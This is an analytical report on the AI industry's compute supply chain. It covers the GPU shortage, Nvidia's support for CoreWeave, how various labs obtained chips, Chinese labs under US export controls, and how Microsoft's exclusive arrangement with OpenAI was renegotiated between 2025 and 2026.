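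The shortage lasted well into 2024. Microsoft told investors in July that it was "constrained on AI capacity", and Amazon said in October that nearly everyone had less capacity than demand, mainly because chips were scarce.

### Nvidia and CoreWeave

Nvidia wanted customers that would not become competitors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft bought its chips in huge numbers, but all three were developing their own. The Information reported that in 2022 Nvidia proposed to lease back the Nvidia servers in the big clouds' data centres and rent them to AI developers itself, including some of the clouds' largest customers. Nvidia's bargaining position improved when ChatGPT set off a rush for GPUs just before the H100 became widely available, but Amazon still refused the proposal.

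CoreWeave, a small company that specialised in renting out GPUs, suited Nvidia better than the biggest clouds did. Futuriom's *Startup Profile* (2023) notes that CoreWeave, unlike AWS and Google Cloud, had no plans to make its own processors. In July 2023 The Information reported that Nvidia was diverting part of its limited supply away from the biggest clouds and giving CoreWeave a generous share.

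CoreWeave's later stock-market filing shows how fast it grew. CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1* gives the GPU counts, and the property news site Bisnow gives the 2022 and 2024 revenue. The 2023 revenue is calculated from the 737% growth Bisnow reports.

| Year | GPUs | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 17,000 | $16 million |
| 2023 | 53,000 | About $229 million |
| 2024 | More than four times as many as in 2023 | $1.92 billion |

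The filing's figure of $229 million for 2023 revenue seems low if, as The Information claimed, CoreWeave was already earning at an annual rate of more than $600 million that summer. Either way, CoreWeave's revenue grew more than a hundredfold in two years.

The chips also helped CoreWeave borrow. In August 2023 it raised $2.3 billion of debt with its H100s as collateral, and planned to spend part of the money on more Nvidia chips (Shilov, 2023, *Cloud Provider Gets $2.3 Billion Debt Using NVIDIA's H100 as Collateral*). By the end of 2024 it had raised $12.9 billion of debt in this way, nearly seven times its revenue that year. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, was also an investor in CoreWeave and one of its customers (Fortune, 2025). It was therefore renting back some of the chips it had sold, an arrangement similar to the circular spending between labs and clouds.

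Nvidia steered chips away from the largest clouds and towards CoreWeave, a newcomer, but much of that supply went to Microsoft, one of the largest clouds. Microsoft could not get enough GPUs for its own data centres, so it rented them from CoreWeave and accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. If Nvidia hoped to spread its chips among more buyers, it only partly succeeded. Cohere and Mistral also rented from CoreWeave, and a cloud that needed customers may have made a real difference to labs of their size.

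CoreWeave's rise is a fairly good example of path dependence. A company with $16 million in revenue could hardly have borrowed billions without an unusual allocation of scarce chips, and each batch of chips made the next loan easier to get. Nvidia's choice of CoreWeave in particular may have been partly luck, since Lambda and a few other small clouds also rented out GPUs and made no chips of their own. It was much more predictable that Nvidia would favour some company of this type.

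### Eight labs and their routes to compute

A lab could avoid the queue by belonging to a company with its own data centres, building its own, or finding a partner that had them. The table lists eight labs that tried one or more of these.

| Lab | Route to compute | Money | Chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | Google reportedly paid over $500 million for DeepMind in 2014 | Google's own TPUs | Builds Google's Gemini models |
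| Meta | In-house | Profits from advertising | About 21,000 Nvidia A100s by 2023 | Still develops models, and now rents some capacity |
| xAI | Its own data centres | $20 billion in a round announced in January 2026 | 100,000 H100s by December 2024 | Bought by SpaceX in February 2026 |
| Mistral | Partners, then its own data centre | €1.3 billion from ASML in 2025 | Wanted perhaps 10,000 H100s in 2023 | Independent |
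| Cohere | Partners, including Oracle | $270 million round in 2023 | No public figure | Independent |
| Inflection | Azure and CoreWeave | $1.3 billion round in 2023 | 22,000 H100s planned for December 2023 | Chief executive joined Microsoft in March 2024 |
| Adept | Rented | About $400 million in total | No public figure | Chief executive joined Amazon in June 2024 |
| Character.AI | Rented | $150 million round in 2023 | Wanted perhaps 10,000 H100s in 2023 | Chief executive joined Google in August 2024 |

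Google bought DeepMind two years before OpenAI signed its first contract with Azure, and DeepMind never again had to compete for cloud capacity in the same way. Alphabet's capital spending was $13 billion in the second quarter of 2024, most of it on servers and data centres. Google sold capacity to other labs while training its own models, so it could decide how much to keep for itself.

Meta's experience suggests that chips alone didn't decide which labs could compete. In 2023 it had about 21,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4, the leading model of that year, on between 10,000 and 25,000 of the same chips. So Meta had the hardware to train a model of roughly that size, but OpenAI did it first. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, so it probably didn't think GPUs were its only problem. Even Meta has since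 needed outside compute. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists a $10 billion contract for Google Cloud to supply Meta, which is also a CoreWeave customer.

xAI is the best evidence that a lab could catch up in compute by building its own cluster, without an early cloud deal. Musk founded it in 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board. By December 2024 its Colossus cluster ran on 100,000 H100s, and it doubled in size within months. The first 100,000 chips would have cost about $3.5 billion at 2023 prices, which few founders could have raised. Nvidia, which also made a much larger deal with OpenAI, joined xAI's $20 billion funding round, and Musk's car company Tesla put in $2 billion.

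xAI did not attract enough customers to use all its chips. Three months after buying xAI, SpaceX began leasing capacity in Colossus to Anthropic, which had more demand than its chips could serve. The lease doesn't prove that xAI's models had failed, because SpaceX was also opening a larger site, Colossus 2, and may have moved its own work there. But a lab short of compute for its own products would not have let a direct competitor use so much of it.

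Mistral, based in Paris, and Cohere, based in Toronto, are much smaller. Oracle invested in Cohere's $270 million round in June 2023 and provides the cloud where Cohere trains and runs its models. In April 2024 Amodei said that the models then in training at leading labs cost close to $1 billion each, and that the cost would reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Cohere's round would have paid for about a quarter of one $1 billion model. A lab with that budget has to compete on something other than scale, such as price, privacy or suitability for particular businesses.

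Mistral has moved further towards owning its compute. It had an early partnership with Microsoft and rented from CoreWeave. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing advanced chips, bought about 11% of Mistral for €1.3 billion, valuing it at nearly €12 billion. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre. A shortage of compute probably limited how large a model either lab could train, but both stayed in business. They also stayed independent, perhaps because they never tried to match the largest labs' spending.

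Inflection was run by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and its investors included Microsoft and Nvidia. It used 3,500 H100s to train a model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Suleyman said in August 2023 that it would have 22,000 running by December. Buying that many would cost about $770 million, well over half of what the lab had just raised. Few independent labs had as many, but in March 2024 Suleyman left to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, in a deal that British regulators later reviewed.

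A shortage of chips can't have been the main reason. Inflection's only well-known product, a chatbot called Pi, was free, so the company had little income to pay for its chips or for the larger cluster its next model would need. Adept, which was building software to operate other software for users, said when its leaders moved to Amazon that continuing with its original plan would have meant spending much of its attention on raising money for its models. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, said it would rely more on other developers' models. It had a popular product, but it no longer needed to train its own large model to offer it.

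Weak revenue and expensive compute are therefore compatible explanations for these three labs. A lab with little income can survive as long as investors cover its costs, but the cost of a leading model was rising several-fold within two years, so each funding round had to be much larger than the last. OpenAI and Anthropic got through this period with help from cloud companies that wanted their business and their models. By 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each had such a partner or a leading lab of its own, so they had less reason to fund another.

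The large companies still wanted the start-ups' staff. Google reportedly spent $2.7 billion on the deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, Character.AI's chief executive, who went on to help lead Gemini. One of the companies in the FTC study wrote in an internal document that the frontier in large AI models was "primarily about money and compute", but that it "also depends strongly on talent". Researchers who want to train very large models have to work somewhere with enough chips, so an early lead in compute also helps a company to hire. The lead therefore reinforces itself, even though none of the three start-ups had signed an exclusive contract like the one that tied OpenAI to Microsoft.

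### Chinese labs and allocation by law

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese lab, unlike an American start-up, therefore could not legally get H100s by paying more or signing a longer contract.

Chinese labs found several substitutes. At first, Nvidia sold them weaker versions of its chips that complied with the export controls. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The fund had also reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls took effect. If so, DeepSeek owed part of its early position to a purchase that its competitors could no longer make a year later.

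Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much compute these chips provide. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat that has to leave the building. From this they calculated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

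The three buildings already in use at Horinger hold an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has roughly 0.76 times the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times. The site's capacity is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States, and about an eighth even at the upper end of the range.

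China is less far behind the US in total compute than a comparison of single sites suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, and the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts it at roughly seven to one. Catching up through Huawei alone would be slow. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower.

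Chinese companies have therefore rented Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, includes a forecast that this foreign capacity will equal 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. If that figure is even roughly right, the labs' access to compute has depended heavily on a gap in the rules, which the US government moved to narrow in November 2026.

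Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, shows how far a lab could get in these conditions. Its Kimi K3 model ranked third on a leading capabilities index when it launched in July 2026, behind two American systems, according to Cain (2026) in *China has subverted the AI race*. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, says the lead is growing from between three and six months to nine as the US closes off smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' outputs for training. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end.

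A sevenfold or ninefold disadvantage in compute leads to a delay of only months. This is weak evidence that chips matter little and better evidence that followers need less compute than leaders. A lab that trains on the outputs of a stronger model, or already knows which methods worked, can skip many of the experiments that use up most of a frontier lab's research compute. Chinese labs also have less compute for serving customers, which affects their revenue more than their place on an index.

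The controls may also have started a feedback loop of the kind in Arthur's model. When Chinese developers adapt their software to Ascend chips, those chips become more useful to the next developer. Some labs might then stay with Huawei even if the US lifted its restrictions. In that case, a deliberate government policy would have caused lock-in, although its aim was to slow China's progress and not to give Huawei a protected market.

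### The labs nobody founded

The eight labs in the table, along with DeepSeek and Moonshot, all had hundreds of millions of dollars, a rich owner, or at least enough backing to train their own models. Comparing these labs can show why some did better than others, but it probably understates how much the chip shortage mattered. It leaves out the researchers who asked for chips in 2023, heard that the wait was six months, and took a job at Google, because nobody can list them.

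One provider could not serve "a growing number of startups." This is the closest thing to direct evidence that access to chips decided which labs could compete, but it is weak. The document does not show how many startups there were, and some wanted only to adapt existing models, so they would not have become frontier labs even with unlimited chips. The FTC staff could not tell whether the provider had since become better able to serve such customers.

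Other evidence suggests that the shortage did not close the market entirely. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes new companies that signed three-year contracts with smaller clouds, worth $10 million to $50 million, for a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs. The largest of these deals came close to the 3,500 chips that Inflection had used for its GPT-3.5-level model, so a team with $50 million could probably have trained a respectable model in 2023. It could not have kept up a year later, when the leading models cost twenty times as much. The missing labs are more likely to be ones that never got to make a second attempt than ones that would have matched OpenAI on their first.

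Moonshot succeeded under export controls, but Chinese labs had a large home market in which the leading American labs barely competed. A new lab in California had no such protection, so Moonshot's success may not show that determined founders there could overcome a shortage of chips.

Better evidence may exist in the records of the companies that rationed chips. A list of rejected requests, with the size of each and the reason for refusal, would show whether providers turned away serious competitors to their partner labs or mostly small customers with short projects. The FTC's orders for documents did not cover Nvidia, which made the first decision about who received chips.

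### What a map of the supply chain can measure

Cen and colleagues tried to measure concentration across the whole industry. Their software searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 AI organisations, and a language model extracted every relationship they described, such as an investment or a supply contract. After cleaning, the data covered November 2022 to October 2026 and contained 37,472 links between 4,520 organisations. The team checked 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed 45, found one partly wrong and could not check the other four.

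The Gini coefficient measures concentration here by how unevenly companies share the links. It is 0 if every company has the same number and 1 if one company has them all.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini coefficient | Links held by the top 10% of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% |
| All links | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% |
| AI models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% |

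Compute is the most concentrated part on this measure, though only slightly more than models. In the compute network, Nvidia has links to 165 organisations outside its own cluster of close partners, compared with 48 for AMD, the next highest.

These figures count relationships, not money. In a given month, a small trial of a cloud service can count as much as Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon. A link counts again each month that journalists mention it, and Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months. For the compute network, Cen and colleagues also calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's share, and get 0.054. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 0.18, so on its face this market looks healthy. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would give a higher figure, which seems almost certain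 given Nvidia's position in AI chips.

The software started by searching for 36 organisations by name. Nvidia was one of them, but AMD and TSMC were not, so some of Nvidia's lead over AMD may come from the search itself. The map is weaker on Chinese labs because the documents are mostly in English and Moonshot was not on the list either. Private contracts are missing unless someone reported them.

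The Gini coefficient fell during 2023 and then rose, even as more companies joined the network. Cen and colleagues interpret the rise as growing concentration. But the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same Herfindahl-Hirschman index also rose, which suggests that concentration fell. Both measures can rise when many small companies join with one or two links each, because the group at the top can grow while becoming a smaller fraction of the network.

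The data also begin in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Microsoft had already been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for more than three years and Google had owned DeepMind for eight. The map can therefore show that a few companies were at the centre of the industry from late 2022, but without earlier data, it cannot show whether the first compute deals put them there.

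## Why did Microsoft's exclusivity over OpenAI end, and what replaced it?

Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights over OpenAI in three contract revisions between January 2025 and April 2026, mainly because OpenAI wanted far more computing than Microsoft was willing to finance. OpenAI now has contracts with many suppliers, worth about $730 billion at face value. Roughly a third of that is with Microsoft, which also has a large stake in OpenAI and a licence to its models until 2032.

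### Three revisions in fifteen months

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres in the United States with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and others. The exclusivity that Microsoft had reaffirmed two years earlier would have ruled this out, so Microsoft published new terms the same day. According to Microsoft (2025), its exclusivity over new capacity became a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer Microsoft new business before taking it elsewhere. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure.

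A right of first refusal can still deter competitors, because a cloud company might spend months preparing a bid for OpenAI's business and then lose it to Microsoft. But the right matters little if its holder keeps declining. Microsoft also kept a stronger right over sales, since Azure remained the only cloud through which customers could reach OpenAI's API.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal after nine months, in the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October. In the same agreement, OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. After the conversion, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion.

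Microsoft's stake reflected its earlier investments, not only its agreement to release OpenAI. Those investments already amounted to 32.5% on the same basis, excluding OpenAI's recent funding rounds, which diluted them. The conversion mostly turned a complicated claim on a capped-profit company into a holding that is easier to value. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to buy Azure services looks more like a payment for its release, though it needed a great deal of computing anyway.

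The third revision of the deal, on 27 April 2026, gave OpenAI the right to sell all its products through any cloud and made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying OpenAI's computing | Microsoft has right of first refusal on new capacity | Right ends; OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft is "primary cloud partner" |
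| Selling OpenAI's API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence | Until 2030 | Exclusive until AGI; models and products until 2032 | Not exclusive; until 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | Both companies pay, until 2030 | Until experts confirm AGI | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

Both companies gained from the revised terms in April. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft had been receiving 20% of OpenAI's sales. OpenAI still pays that percentage, but a cap limits the total, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own AI revenue. OpenAI's larger gain was access to customers who buy software through Amazon or Google.

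### The clause on artificial general intelligence

The early contracts excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence because OpenAI's nonprofit was determined to keep AGI out of any one company's hands. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could decide when the lab had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

This put Microsoft in an awkward position, because it was building products such as its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models. If Microsoft thought there was a one-in-ten chance each year that the board would declare AGI, its chance of still having its full rights after five years would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Even if the board never used the clause, the possibility that it might gave OpenAI bargaining power.

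The clause may have been harder to invoke than it sounds. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately defined AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profit. OpenAI was nowhere near that. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. The day after the October agreement, Nadella told investors that he did not expect AGI "as defined, at least, by us in our contract" anytime soon (Microsoft, 2025).

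Even so, Microsoft bargained to weaken the clause. Under the October terms, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed it. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within computing limits, which were set far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

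If a few experts had verified that AGI had arrived, Microsoft would still have lost its exclusive licence, Azure's exclusivity over the API and the revenue share. OpenAI would have profited from that finding at Microsoft's expense, and billions of dollars a year depended on how the experts interpreted a disputed term.

The April 2026 revision removed this conflict. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, interprets this to mean that the clause is gone. Microsoft gained certainty about its income. OpenAI lost a possible way out of the payments, but the cap and the end of exclusivity gave it much of what a declaration would have.

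### Why Microsoft let go

By October 2025 OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending and hoped eventually to add $1 trillion a year. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* judged this far more than Microsoft would want on its balance sheet, and Microsoft's spending supports that. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*, Microsoft spent a little over $145 billion on capital projects of every kind in the year to June 2026. At that rate, OpenAI's $1.4 trillion commitment would have taken up nearly ten years of Microsoft's capital spending.

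Azure did not have the capacity either. Hood told investors in October 2025 that Microsoft had been short of capacity for many quarters and would remain so until at least June 2026. Microsoft prioritized its own products and research teams, so Azure's customers bore most of the shortage. Because Microsoft could not supply enough compute, its exclusivity was holding back OpenAI, in which it owned a quarter of the shares.

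On the same call, an analyst asked why another large cloud company, probably Oracle, had taken business that was "rightfully Microsoft's". Nadella answered that Microsoft turned down demand that was too concentrated in one customer, place or type of computing. He had an obvious reason to say this after losing a contract, but Microsoft's accounts give him some support. Foley reports that OpenAI made up 45%, or about $280 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion in unfulfilled cloud orders at the end of 2025, and that this share worried some investors.

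OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement to its conversion, because money from SoftBank and other investors depended on completing it. Microsoft was therefore in its strongest bargaining position in October 2025. It secured Azure revenue and access to OpenAI's models, but gave up the right to supply OpenAI's computing.

Microsoft's exclusivity over OpenAI's API ended under further pressure from OpenAI's deal with Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

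The Amazon deal was hard to reconcile with the October terms. OpenAI could offer products other than the API on any cloud, but any API product it developed with another company had to stay on Azure. An agent platform has to call OpenAI's models constantly, so a customer using Frontier through Amazon would get much of what the API provides. Whether that made Frontier an API product could reasonably be argued either way. Microsoft signalled that it might dispute the deal but did not sue, and two months later it gave up the exclusivity.

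Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had originally helped tie OpenAI to it, but by 2026 the stake probably discouraged Microsoft from suing or enforcing its contract too strictly. Because it owned about 27% of OpenAI, Microsoft would in effect have paid about $270 million of every $1 billion it won in damages. A long dispute might also have delayed Amazon's investment, some of which could help OpenAI pay its Azure bills.

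### The deals that replaced exclusivity

OpenAI bought from other cloud providers before the last revision. It agreed to use Google's cloud in the summer of 2025 and signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon within a week of the October agreement. The February 2026 deal added $100 billion to that contract.

| Supplier | What OpenAI agreed to | Investment or shares |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion of computing | None announced with the deal |
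| Microsoft | A further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI (October 2025) |
| Amazon | About $138 billion of computing | Amazon plans to invest $50 billion |
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts of systems, under a letter of intent | First up to $100 billion, then $30 billion, invested in OpenAI |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of GPUs | OpenAI can earn up to 160 million AMD shares |
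| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI helps design | None announced with the deal |

The three chip agreements, all from September and October 2025, total 26 gigawatts, more than 80 times the power that Colossus needed in March 2025. They are much less firm than that total suggests. A nonbinding letter of intent proposed that Nvidia invest $10 billion for each gigawatt installed, but in February 2026 Nvidia joined Amazon's funding round with $30 billion instead. AskFuzz's *OpenAI July revenue beats entire Q2 performance*, a news summary citing CNBC, later described talks about Nvidia possibly providing up to $250 billion in funding support for an Ohio data centre that OpenAI wants to lease.

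AMD's deal with OpenAI reverses the usual compute-for-equity arrangement, because the supplier gives shares to the lab. AMD granted OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages as it installs more AMD chips and as AMD's share price passes a series of targets, ending at $600. At that price, all the shares would be worth $96 billion. The warrants work like a rebate that grows with each purchase, and if OpenAI stops buying, it loses any it hasn't earned. AMD was the weaker chip supplier and seems to have paid heavily for a customer that would make its products credible.

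OpenAI can also use AMD's chips without owning them. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the cloud company TensorWave will supply 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years, nearly 8% of the 6 gigawatts in the main agreement.

OpenAI has changed its own plans several times. Four months after the $1.4 trillion figure, it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a presentation in July raised the estimate. Outsiders who add up the contracts get different figures again:

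| Estimate | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Infrastructure commitments, many of them provisional |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | About $600 billion | Planned compute spending by 2030 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $856 billion | Compute spending in an investor presentation |
| The broker Bernstein, November 2026 | $614 billion | Likely spending to 2030 under disclosed contracts |
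| AIStockWire, November 2026 | $730.4 billion | Face value of signed contracts, including upper limits |

The two November figures are compatible because Bernstein's estimate stops at 2030, while many of the contracts run longer. 杨 (2026) reports the estimate in Chinese in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Bernstein expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031, about 14 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and warns that delays and cancellations could reduce the total.

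OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave add up to $710 billion, and CoreWeave's is worth up to $22.4 billion of that. The four contracts make up nearly all of the OpenAI total in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), so the total seems to leave out most of the chip agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The companies announced those agreements in gigawatts, and much of the hardware may reach OpenAI through cloud contracts that are already counted.

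Nobody outside the companies knows how easily OpenAI could leave its contracts. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and none of OpenAI's, but of the two labs, only Anthropic has published its terms, in a share-offering document. The difference is therefore no evidence that OpenAI's contracts are easier to cancel.

The new arrangement moves much of the borrowing to suppliers. In June 2026, OpenAI had no debt and spent only $46 million a quarter on capital projects (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). Oracle has to build first and collect from OpenAI later. In November, Oracle said that a $20 billion fundraising had left the contract fully funded, and warned in advance that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The plan relies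 partly on financing from vendors, the companies that sell Oracle its equipment (EconoTimes, 2026, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*).

Full funding means that Oracle can pay for the buildings and machines, but it doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will be able to pay Oracle. In its July presentation, OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion in cash, less than it had previously forecast. Bernstein thinks these contracts pose little short-term risk to the largest cloud companies. It worries more about specialist suppliers with expensive loans, which would suffer most if the computing shortage ended and they had to find new customers.

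### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

While OpenAI was finding other suppliers, Microsoft still got most of its AI revenue from OpenAI. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI under their commercial agreements, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft another $6 billion, about three months of that revenue.

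The article estimates that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Nadella had said that Microsoft's AI business had annualized revenue of more than $37 billion in the quarter to March, up 123% on the year before. If growth was steady before and after that quarter, AI revenue for the full year was about $34 billion, and OpenAI's payments of $24.1 billion were 71% of that. The estimate assumes that Microsoft counts everything OpenAI pays it as AI revenue. OpenAI's payments were only about 7% of the $332 billion total revenue in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026). Losing OpenAI would therefore badly damage Microsoft's standing in AI and Azure's growth, but it would not threaten the company.

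The $24.1 billion includes both Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales and fees for computing, and analysts wanted to know the split. By a rough calculation, computing was probably the larger part. If OpenAI's revenue over those 12 months was twice its 2025 total, or $26 billion, a 20% share would have given Microsoft $5.2 billion, leaving almost $19 billion for cloud services. Microsoft has to run data centres to earn the cloud fees, while the revenue share costs it almost nothing.

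Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* points out that Microsoft, as an investor in its largest AI customer, finances part of its own reported sales. That was a fair description of the early years, but Microsoft's investment explains little of what OpenAI paid it in 2026. By June 2026, Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. Even if OpenAI had saved all of that money for that year, it would have covered less than half of its payments to Microsoft, so most of the money must have come from customers and other investors.

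OpenAI's finances now affect Microsoft's profits too. Microsoft's investments in the lab produced net losses of $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025, then a net gain of $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026. The gain came mainly from OpenAI's restructuring, so it does not show that the lab was profitable. In the quarter to September 2025, before the restructuring, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses cost it about $4.1 billion.

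Microsoft has tried to reduce this dependence. In June 2026 it released seven AI models of its own, called MAI, for tasks including image editing, speech and coding. These are the kind of in-house models Gates had wanted in 2019. Microsoft has also invested in Mistral and Anthropic, and its holding in Anthropic gained $3.2 billion in value in one quarter of 2026. Anthropic has become another large Azure customer, with a $30 billion commitment, though that is an eighth of OpenAI's latest one.

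Microsoft's data centre commitments will be slower to change. At the end of June, it had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and some for 20 years. Orders from its commercial customers, including OpenAI, averaged only about 2.3 years. Hood and Nadella argue that Microsoft can use the same buildings for any customer and buys the chips only shortly before it needs them. That argument is strongest while Azure has more demand than it can meet.

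### How strong was the lock-in?

OpenAI was arguably never firmly locked in. It negotiated its way out of exclusivity in 15 months, without a lawsuit or any disclosed penalty, and remained one of the leading labs throughout. Microsoft let it use other providers when Azure could not meet its needs. On this reading, both companies could gain from changing the contract, and OpenAI could buy back Microsoft's exclusive right cheaply because Microsoft no longer wanted to use it.

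The other reading rests partly on how long the restrictions lasted. Microsoft had exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's computing for five and a half years, from July 2019 to January 2025, and OpenAI's API, launched in 2020, stayed on Azure for almost six years. Microsoft still has its stake, a licence until 2032 and a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030. The lack of a court ruling is poor evidence that Microsoft's rights were weak, because companies also settle when they expect to lose in court.

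Both readings are partly right, because exclusivity covered two different things. By 2025 it did little to restrict OpenAI's purchases of computing. Microsoft was neither able nor willing to supply all the computing OpenAI wanted, so OpenAI could get most of what it needed soon after its demand outgrew Azure. Even the $250 billion commitment was a smaller burden than it looks, because OpenAI would have had to buy the computing from someone. If Azure charged 5% more than the best alternative, the commitment would cost OpenAI about $11.9 billion extra.

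The lock-in was stronger on the selling side. Microsoft had good reason to keep it, because Azure gained customers when no other cloud company could sell OpenAI's API. OpenAI had to give up the business of companies that preferred to buy through Amazon or Google, while Anthropic sold Claude to them. Nobody has published an estimate of those lost sales, but they may well have been the largest cost of the 2019 deal. OpenAI began to recover them only after Amazon offered $50 billion and Microsoft decided not to go to court.

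## Do the cloud investors control the labs?

No cloud company can elect the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic, and none has a publicly known seat on either board. But from 2019 Microsoft had a veto over OpenAI's largest decisions, and in November 2023 its offer to hire the lab's staff helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal within five days. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no votes. Their power over Anthropic comes mostly from the computing they supply and the customers they bring.

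### Five ways to influence a lab

Shareholders with votes choose the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. An approval right lets an investor block certain decisions without sitting on the board. A board member can vote, while an observer may attend meetings but not vote. A supplier can withhold computing power or the money to pay for it. A rich company can also threaten to hire a lab's staff, even without a contract with the lab.

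At the end of 2026 these powers lie in different hands:

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for directors | The OpenAI Foundation appoints them; Microsoft owns about 27% of the shares | A trust elects most of them and the founders control the vote on the rest |
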